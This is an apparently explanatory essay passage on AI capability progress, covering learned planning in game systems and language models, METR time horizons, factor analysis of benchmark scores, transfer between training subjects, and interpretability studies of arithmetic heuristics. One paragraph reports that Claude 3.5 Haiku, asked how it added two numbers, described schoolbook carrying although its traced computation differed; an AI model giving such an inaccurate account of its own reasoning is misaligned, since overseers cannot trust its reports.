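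AlphaGo's design is close to the combination Minsky described in 1961, in which pattern recognition and learning make search practical. It left out what he called planning, because it did not set itself subgoals. AlphaGo surpassed human players at looking ahead without this mechanism, which he had thought would be essential for hard problems.

DeepMind then built systems that relied less on human knowledge. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules, without human games. MuZero, which followed in 2019, looked ahead using a model it had learned instead of the rules. It learned three functions: one turns observations into a hidden state, one predicts the next hidden state and reward after an action, and one estimates the best move and the likely result from a hidden state. The second function does the job of LeCun's world model. MuZero matched AlphaZero in the board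 games and also learned 57 Atari video games.

DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for each game, so the one that played chess could not play Go. Vision researchers had worked the same way after AlexNet, using one method for many problems but training again for each.

### Language models on block puzzles

Large language models were not designed as planners, and the early ones could hardly plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes block puzzles given to GPT-3, BLOOM, and a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. All three models did poorly, even though the puzzles had at most five blocks and most could be solved in eight steps or fewer. *PlanBench* (2022), which turned such puzzles into a standard benchmark, reports that GPT-4 also fell short on most of the blocks tests.

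PlanBench also includes a disguised version of the puzzles, Mystery Blocksworld. The rules are the same, but the words are misleading. For example, picking up a block might be called "attack". A program that works from the logic alone should not be affected. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the normal puzzles, but no ordinary model reached 5 per cent on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent even when the researchers told it how to translate the words back. This was good evidence that the models relied heavily on familiar wording.

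Models that write out long chains of reasoning changed the result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight areas. The problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers compared the models with the best specialised planners, which had 30 minutes for each problem. They then replaced every name with random letters and ran the test again.

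| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best specialised planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini may have recognised some of the disguised problems. Corrêa and colleagues found that its written reasoning consistently identified the original puzzle from its structure, for instance a grid in which someone pushes boxes, in four of the eight areas and never in the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it did not. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the second group.

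In the blocks puzzles, Gemini also used a trick of its own, often moving every block to the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This avoids the Sussman anomaly but takes extra moves. The researchers counted any valid plan as a success, but specialised planners remain clearly better at finding the shortest one.

The specialised planners also need far less computing power. Each ran on a single processor core and typically took only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The specialised planners were stronger in some areas too, such as problems about planetary rovers, where the best one solved 34 of 45 and Gemini solved 16. A company that only had to schedule deliveries would have little reason to use a language model to do it.

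A dedicated planning component still helps some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) adds a pipeline that uses a formal planning language descended from STRIPS. On four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent, but Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without it. GPT-5-mini therefore lacked some planning ability that Gemini 3 Flash already had, and the difference seems to come from training.

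Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. Developers did that training largely for mathematics, programming and similar work. If Corrêa and colleagues are right, planning improved along with other kinds of reasoning rather than through a separate project. But the companies don't publish their training data, which may have included planning puzzles.

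### Why long tasks test more than planning

Real work seldom comes with fully stated rules and goals, as a block puzzle does, so researchers also measure how long a task a model can finish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes about half the time.

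METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, so the horizon doubled at least once every four and a half months on average.

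METR attaches several warnings to these numbers:

- It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound and not an estimate.
- In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which cut the values for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The January figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from before that correction.
- A horizon describes how hard a task is for people. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster, and the figure doesn't mean that it can replace a person for two working days.
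- The tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and the people whose times METR uses usually come to them without the background knowledge of an experienced employee.

Half the time is also a low standard. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's results roughly fit a simple model in which the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. If $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then:

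$$p = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

By Ord's formula, with a horizon of 16 hours, the model would succeed 90 per cent of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR did not measure these rates, but they show why a model with a long horizon can still fail often on short tasks.

Planning is only part of what such a task requires. To find out why a company's website sometimes loses orders, a model has to read unfamiliar code, choose what to test, remember what it has ruled out, notice when its own fix breaks something else, and decide when it has finished. Its first plan might take a minute to make and be wrong, and success would then depend on noticing the error. A model's horizon could double because it remembers more or catches more of its own mistakes, even if its ability to plan stayed the same.

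Scorpion Maidu plans nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on formal problems, but it could not begin to repair a website, because someone would first have to describe the whole situation in a formal language. A rising time horizon is good evidence that AI systems can do more useful work, but a forecaster can't use it to judge whether planning, memory or error-checking has individually been replicated.

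### When "one at a time" was accurate

"One at a time" describes well how engineers built vision and planning from about 1960 to 2012. Vision programs used edge-finders and planning programs used STRIPS operators, and neither tool helped with the other task. The phrase describes the problems themselves less well, since Minsky and Papert had found by 1970 that the parts of a vision system could not be finished separately.

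The view that AI progress is the replication of separate capabilities was half true between 2012 and about 2020. Researchers in many fields used the same kinds of network and the same training procedure, but AlexNet, which classified images, and AlphaGo, which played Go, could not do each other's tasks. An engineer who wanted another capability could reuse the method but needed new data and another round of training.

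The view that AI progress is the replication of separate capabilities has been mostly false since the early 2020s, when developers began to release single models that work with pictures, text and code. The same model can now read a chart and solve a planning puzzle. Developers still sometimes work on one capability at a time when they fix weaknesses. Su and colleagues, for instance, suggest that their breakdown of visual abilities could guide the collection of training data for particular skills. This approach adds examples to a shared network and does not require a new mechanism.

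| Capability | Hand-built mechanisms | What replaced them | What it shares with other capabilities | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Edge-finders, Marr's three stages, counts of edge directions | Convolutional networks from 2012, then transformers | The training procedure and chips from 2012; most of the network in models that also handle text | Pictures with something wrong in them, and some illusions (February 2026) |
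| Counting, tracing and comparing things in a picture | Programs that grouped lines and regions into objects | Models trained on pictures and text together | Most of the network | Astra scored 27.5 per cent at counting in Su and colleagues' test, which leaves out questions that models found easy (November 2026) |
| Planning when the rules are known | Means-ends analysis, STRIPS operators, search that ignores delete lists | Learned evaluation in games from 2016; language models that reason at length | Convolutional networks, in AlphaGo; general training in reasoning, in language models | Finding the shortest plan, and doing it cheaply. Specialised planners are still better at both. |
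| Completing long tasks | None that worked across many kinds of task | Language models with tools and memory | Nearly everything, since a long task also needs reading, memory and error-checking | High reliability. METR's tasks are too short to measure the best models well (2026). |

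## Do the abilities of AI systems rise separately or together?

If capabilities arrive one at a time, a language model's score in mathematics should be a poor predictor of how well it writes code. The histories of vision and planning cover only two capabilities, but test scores let researchers compare many at once, as psychologists have done with people for more than a century.

### The general factor in human test scores

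In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. The usual measure is the correlation between two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The average correlation between human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

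Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved dimensions that could account for such correlations. A close relative, principal component analysis, gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores. It chooses the weights so that the total captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If $K$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the share of the variation that this first dimension captures is:

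$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

For ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the share is 55 per cent. It would still be 10 per cent for ten unrelated tests and 25 per cent for four, so a large share is less impressive when there are only a few tests.

In people, the first dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists call this dimension the general factor, or *g*. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. Most researchers accept the statistical pattern, but many dispute that it has a single cause.

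### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the pattern could arise without any general ability. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, date his insight to 1914.

Suppose the mind contains $N$ small abilities that vary independently between people, each with a variance of 1. A test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. One test uses a fraction $p$ of the abilities, chosen at random, and another uses a fraction $q$, also chosen at random.

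1. The variances of independent abilities add up, so the first score has a variance of $pN$ and the second a variance of $qN$.
2. The chance that both tests use a given ability is $pq$, so they share about $pqN$ abilities.
3. Only the shared abilities make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is $pqN$.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

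$$r=\frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN \times qN}}=\sqrt{pq}$$

With $p = 0.25$ and $q = 0.36$, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$. If there are 1,000 abilities, the tests use 250 and 360 of them and share about 90.

A third test that uses 64 per cent of the abilities would correlate with the other two at 0.4 and 0.48. The three correlations are exactly what Spearman would expect if one general ability influenced the tests with strengths of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, since $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a general factor that fits the correlations perfectly, even though the mind being tested has no general ability.

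More correlational data would not settle the matter. *Measuring mental capacity* describes the two models as "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different pictures of the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) likewise concludes that correlations can't distinguish them.

Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson only restated Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. The objection has some merit, because a person's total across all the small abilities in Thomson's model plays the role of *g*. A believer in *g* could therefore say that Thomson had just explained what it is made of. But a forecaster needs to know whether builders have one thing to improve or many, and the two models imply opposite answers.

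Thomson's argument gives Minsky's view limited support, because a bag of tricks can produce a strong general factor only if most of the tricks are useful for many problems. When each test uses a quarter of all abilities, each ability is useful for about a quarter of the tests, which is a lot for a trick. If each test drew on a random 1 per cent of the abilities, the correlation between tests would be only 0.01.

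The overlap would have to be even larger for AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks in its database. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). Thomson's formula gives a correlation of 0.73 only if a typical benchmark uses about 73 per cent of all abilities. So either language models use most of their abilities on a typical benchmark, or those abilities don't vary independently.

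### What factor studies of language models found

Researchers began applying these methods to language models in 2023, with each model taking the place of a person. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied models from around the time of GPT-3 and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, text prediction and reasoning.

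A model that was strong in one of the three abilities was not always strong in the others. BLOOM, a large open model, was well ahead of OpenAI's best InstructGPT model at predicting text but far behind it in reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. This is some evidence for separate abilities, but 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor statistical model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.9.

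Larger samples pointed to one main factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public website, many of them slight variations on each other, and cut the list to 591. They found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor measured intelligence or only the kind of achievement a school exam might measure.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examines the benchmark scores of base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Three dimensions captured about 97 per cent of the variation in scores. The largest was close to an average of all the benchmarks, and the other two emphasised reasoning and programming.

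The models in these studies are now old, but studies of newer models have found much the same. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large dimension and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one dominant factor, with up to three dimensions larger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found one factor across six domains of creativity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found one in a much larger sample.

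| Study | Sample | Share of variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33 per cent, then 31 and 17 |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 tests | About 66 per cent |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80 per cent |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50 per cent |
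| Kearns (February 2026) | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | 72 per cent of the variation that the factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75 per cent |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (April 2026) | A collection of benchmark results named WILD | Almost 70 per cent |
| Krakauer (April 2026) | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90 per cent |
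| *AGC-Bench* (July 2026) | 83 models, 6 domains of creativity | 81.5 per cent |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and different numbers of tests. Krakauer's 90 per cent comes from only five benchmarks, for example, and Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates. But in every study since 2023, the largest dimension explains about as much of the variation in scores as it does in people, or more.

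### Is it only size and date?

Newer models tend to be better at everything than older ones, and large models tend to be better than small ones. That alone can produce a general factor. Suppose four models have these scores on two tests:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A (2023) | 20 | 30 |
| B (2023) | 30 | 20 |
| C (2025) | 70 | 80 |
| D (2025) | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics, but across all four models the correlation between the two scores is 0.92. Two teams working separately, one on coding and the other on mathematics, could have produced these scores. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since a benchmark with scores from 2019 to 2025 will tend to correlate with any other that covers the same years.

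Krakauer controlled for release date by estimating how much each benchmark score rises per year and keeping only the amount by which each model was above or below that trend. Date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation, depending on the benchmark. The general factor accounted for 77 per cent of what was left, down from 90 per cent of the original variation. Models that were above the trend in one subject were usually above it in the others too. The weakest remaining correlation, between school arithmetic problems and graduate-level science questions, was 0.47.

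Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is breaking up. It captured 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He acknowledges that four models are too few to show this.

Another piece of his evidence is weaker than it looks. After subtracting the general factor, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and if some are above zero, others must be below it. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

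When Kearns controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters, the average correlation between his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor found in earlier studies is largely a proxy for scale, and that his own statistical model, which includes size, replaces it with three narrower factors that explain 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the variance.

His results don't quite support that. He made two changes, adding size and allowing scores to follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. When he used the curve without adding size, he got almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to have split the general factor. Size also accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the original factor. Training computation might have accounted for more, because a parameter count leaves out how much text a model was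 trained on. Chinchilla, for example, could beat the larger Gopher because it was trained on more text.

Neither study controls for both model size and release date. Krakauer's correction for date may leave in some effect of size, because large and small models come out in the same month. Kearns's correction for size may leave in some effect of better data and training methods, which spread through the whole industry over time.

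*AGC-Bench* controls for the models' scores in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. One factor still captures 76.8 per cent of the remaining variation in creativity. So something besides fluid reasoning links the models' scores on creative tasks, but it could still be model size.

Psychologists who want to know whether a model has something like human *g* need to control for its size, but size may be the explanation a forecaster is looking for. Supporters of general learning claim that more computation improves nearly every ability, so they would expect a general factor to turn out to be computation. A general factor that tracks release date is more of a problem for them. A model released a year later has usually had more computation, but its developers have also had another year to work on coding, mathematics and other subjects separately.

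Ruan and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations. They compared models within a single family, such as the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which developers generally train with the same recipe and release together. Within each family, the largest dimension of the scores rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of its variation. Developers don't add a coding mechanism between the 7-billion and 70-billion versions, so separate work on each capability can't explain why their scores rise together.

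This is the best evidence here for a general learner, but it covers base models from 2024 and earlier. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining, often on particular kinds of problems.

### Uneven abilities

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once.

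Its small second dimension is some evidence for the contingent world. Models at one end were relatively good at operating computers and completing office tasks, and relatively bad at interpreting images and doing very hard mathematics. The five models furthest in that direction were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was furthest in the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

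The pattern has lasted in part. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's results in the two subjects with its general score. Nearly every generation did better in software engineering than expected from its general score. Most did worse in mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point. A Claude model would therefore tend to beat a rival with the same general score in software engineering and lose to it in mathematics, although its disadvantage in mathematics is smaller than before.

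Rankings can also change with what a benchmark measures. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that the models with the best scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles were not always those people preferred on LMArena, a site where users vote between two answers. They argue that researchers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence underlies the scores.

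A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven abilities, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If three models score 20, 40 and 60 on one test and 2, 4 and 6 on another, the correlation is 1, even though all three do badly on the second test. GPT-6 Astra can therefore be far worse at counting than at seeing fine detail without contradicting the factor studies in the table.

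Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test of remembering last month's work, there is no variation to analyse, and researchers would normally drop the test. The same happens with a benchmark that every model has mastered.

### Does training in one subject help with others?

To find out whether learning mathematics makes a model better at anything else, someone has to train a model on mathematics and test it on other subjects, because correlations can't show this.

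In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere trained some models on text alone and others on text and computer code. Adding code raised programming performance twelvefold. It also brought modest gains outside programming, improving reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2 per cent, relative to the models trained on text alone.

Whether gains in mathematics spread to other abilities depends on the kind of training. In 2025 Maggie Huan, Xiang Yue and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that had been further trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics improved little in other areas. Because the models' developers had used different data and methods, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics only. Copies trained by reinforcement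 learning, with rewards for correct answers, also improved in other subjects, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities.

A plausible explanation is that reinforcement changes a model less than imitation does. It strengthens approaches the model already sometimes tries, such as checking a result or splitting up a problem, which are useful well beyond mathematics. Imitation trains the model to answer in somebody else's style, which may not suit other tasks.

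Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found a limit to this in the same year. They collected about 92,000 problems in six domains and used them for reinforcement learning. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless the training included problems of the same kind. The first three subjects are more common than the others in the text that models first learn from. Training on one subject may therefore mostly bring out abilities that a model has already partly learned.

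All three experiments used fairly small models by current standards, and the leading companies rarely publish comparable experiments, but their spending is indirect evidence. Epoch AI points out that developers are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if training on mathematics were enough to teach accounting. But they might also buy such environments because each one improves many other skills.

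### Which position the scores support

Correlations between benchmark scores persist after controlling for date and model size, and they appear within model families whose members differ mainly in scale. This contradicts a strict version of Minsky's view, in which every capability needs its own mechanism, because that version predicts weak correlations and hardly any transfer. A looser version, in which models have many small mechanisms and reuse most of them, fits the same scores. But it doesn't help us count capabilities, because improving one mechanism would raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

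Most of the studies found one dominant dimension of ability that rises with computation, as supporters of a general learning method would expect. But a general learner alone does not explain why training on mathematics helped less with logic puzzles than with science, or why a company's priorities showed in its models' scores. The evidence fits a general learner whose strengths also depend on what its developers choose to teach it.

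People who think AI systems are missing a few parts would predict the same dominant dimension, but with some abilities staying low while the general score rises. Factor studies provide almost no evidence for or against this, because they can't detect an ability that every model lacks. A better test would be to track one ability, such as remembering earlier sessions, across several generations of models and see whether it improves as their general scores rise.

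The scores are strong evidence against treating capabilities as independent in a forecast, as Davidson did in his calculation for a known number of remaining tasks. For language models, success on some benchmarks is good evidence that success on others will follow, at least where models already show some ability. How long this continues depends partly on which of Epoch AI's two worlds is closer to ours. In the deep world, progress on the remaining capabilities is largely a by-product of progress elsewhere. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for each improvement, and capabilities would stop rising together if the money ran out.

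## What trained networks contain: heuristics or general procedures

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has one general ability or many small ones that it reuses, because either could make benchmark scores rise together.

A trick in a machine is either engineered or learned. People design and install engineered tricks, as programmers did with STRIPS operators. Training produces learned tricks without anyone specifying them, as it did with the edge filters in AlexNet's first layer. Both kinds may do the same job, but each engineered trick takes up somebody's working time, while a learned one mostly uses data and computation.

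### Learning skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text divides into a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful quanta first. The paper compares quanta to the mindless agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*.

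If skills arrive one at a time, it seems odd that a network's error falls so smoothly as it grows. Their explanation takes three steps:

1. Rank the skills by how often they help with a prediction, and assume that this frequency follows a power law. The skill at rank $k$ helps on a share $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ of the text.
2. Suppose a network has learned the first $n$ skills. Its average error is $a$ where it has the skill it needs and a higher value, $b$, where it doesn't.
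3. Its avoidable error then depends only on how often it needs a skill that it lacks:

$$L_n - a = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, for example, the most common skill covers 61 per cent of the text, so 39 per cent of the avoidable error remains after a network learns it. After the network learns 10 skills, 5.8 per cent remains, and after 100 skills, 0.6 per cent. The network still learns each skill abruptly, but the later drops in the average error are too small to see.

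Real language models have a much smaller $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models. At that value, learning ten times as many skills would cut the avoidable error by only 17 per cent, and halving it would require about 4,200 times as many skills. A model could therefore learn a very large number of new skills while its loss improved only slightly.

The theory worked well on an artificial task made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network received 100 binary digits and had to work out whether three particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones, without being told which three. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average error fell smoothly.

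The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 correct predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that depended on similar connections. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. The researchers chose the number of groups, so the method doesn't show how many skills a model has. Most predictions improved at several model sizes rather than all at once. This may be because several skills contribute to each prediction, or because learning is gradual. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are discrete.

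### Skills that depend on other skills

Later work has kept the basic idea but found faults in the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the benefit of larger networks but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups researchers recover often don't match skills a person would recognise, and that the theory typically treats skills as independent.

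*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) drops the assumption that skills are independent. In its model, a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of demand to difficulty, and difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, $x^8$ is hard to compute directly, but easy for a network that can square a number, because it can square three times. A network can therefore learn a skill needed in 1 per cent of examples before one needed in 2 per cent, if earlier learning has made the first less than half as difficult as the second.

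They also found that the mix of training data affects whether a network builds on what it knows. They trained small networks on simple tasks and on harder tasks that each combined a simple one with something new. When the two kinds were about equally common, the networks learned the simple tasks first. When the harder tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them directly, apparently by shortcuts. So the same training method can produce reusable parts or separate tricks, depending on the examples.

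### Arithmetic from partial rules

The most direct evidence for a bag of tricks in language models comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four open models. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity during another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed a lot, the component was important.

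Nikankin and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters does arithmetic with what they call a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to account for most of its accuracy. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple patterns. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others might respond to an even first number. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers, and the correct answer usually got the highest total.

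To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, so the other rules partly made up for the loss. The problems the model got wrong had more matching rules than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer less support in total.

The rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. However, Llama 3 reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes adding column by column hard. The researchers acknowledge that a model reading one digit at a time might work differently.

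In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found more orderly arithmetic in three mid-sized models. The models represented numbers as points on a helix. A point's position along the helix's length records the number's size, and its position around the helix records where the number falls in a repeating cycle. The helix was important for addition and subtraction and also played a part in multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating it. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that repeating patterns of this kind are only part of a wider set of heuristics, so the two findings may be partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

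### A compact algorithm for clock arithmetic

The idea of adding by rotation came from studies of much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Their "clock" had 113 numbers.

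The networks learned to turn each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can combine two angles by multiplying and subtracting, because of a standard identity:

$$\cos(wa+wb)=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With 113 numbers, the correct answer would score 1 and the answer next to it 0.998, so the networks used several rotations at different speeds to separate the two.

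These networks first memorised their training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, an effect called grokking. Performance jumped as the network removed the memorised answers, but the rotation method had been forming gradually alongside them, which a count of finished capabilities would have missed. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up before sudden success on other tasks, without the early memorisation.

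Training doesn't always find the same algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which other networks learned a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and some used several methods in parallel. But in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that did the same sums with pictures of numbers also learned rotation.

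A procedure can be general within one task and of little use in others. Rotation, for example, solves every problem in clock arithmetic, so it is more than a heuristic. It may still be a trick in Minsky's sense, because a network that has learned it can't use it to translate a sentence.

### Parts that many tasks share

The reverse is also possible, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they built a more readable copy of part of the network, with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept or pattern. They traced how features affected one another, then changed some in the real model to see whether its answer changed as expected.

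To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

The feature for 6 plus 9 covers only a small part of arithmetic, but the model used it in many other contexts. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the next cost in a table. It also helped the model predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

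The model also shared features across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms derived from English, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. If this continues with scale, larger models will need fewer separate tricks for each language.

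Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their examples show that shared parts exist, but not how much of the model they make up.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the rule behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives from the masses of the planet and its sun and the distance between them.

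The network's predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy if it had already worked out something like Newton's law. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

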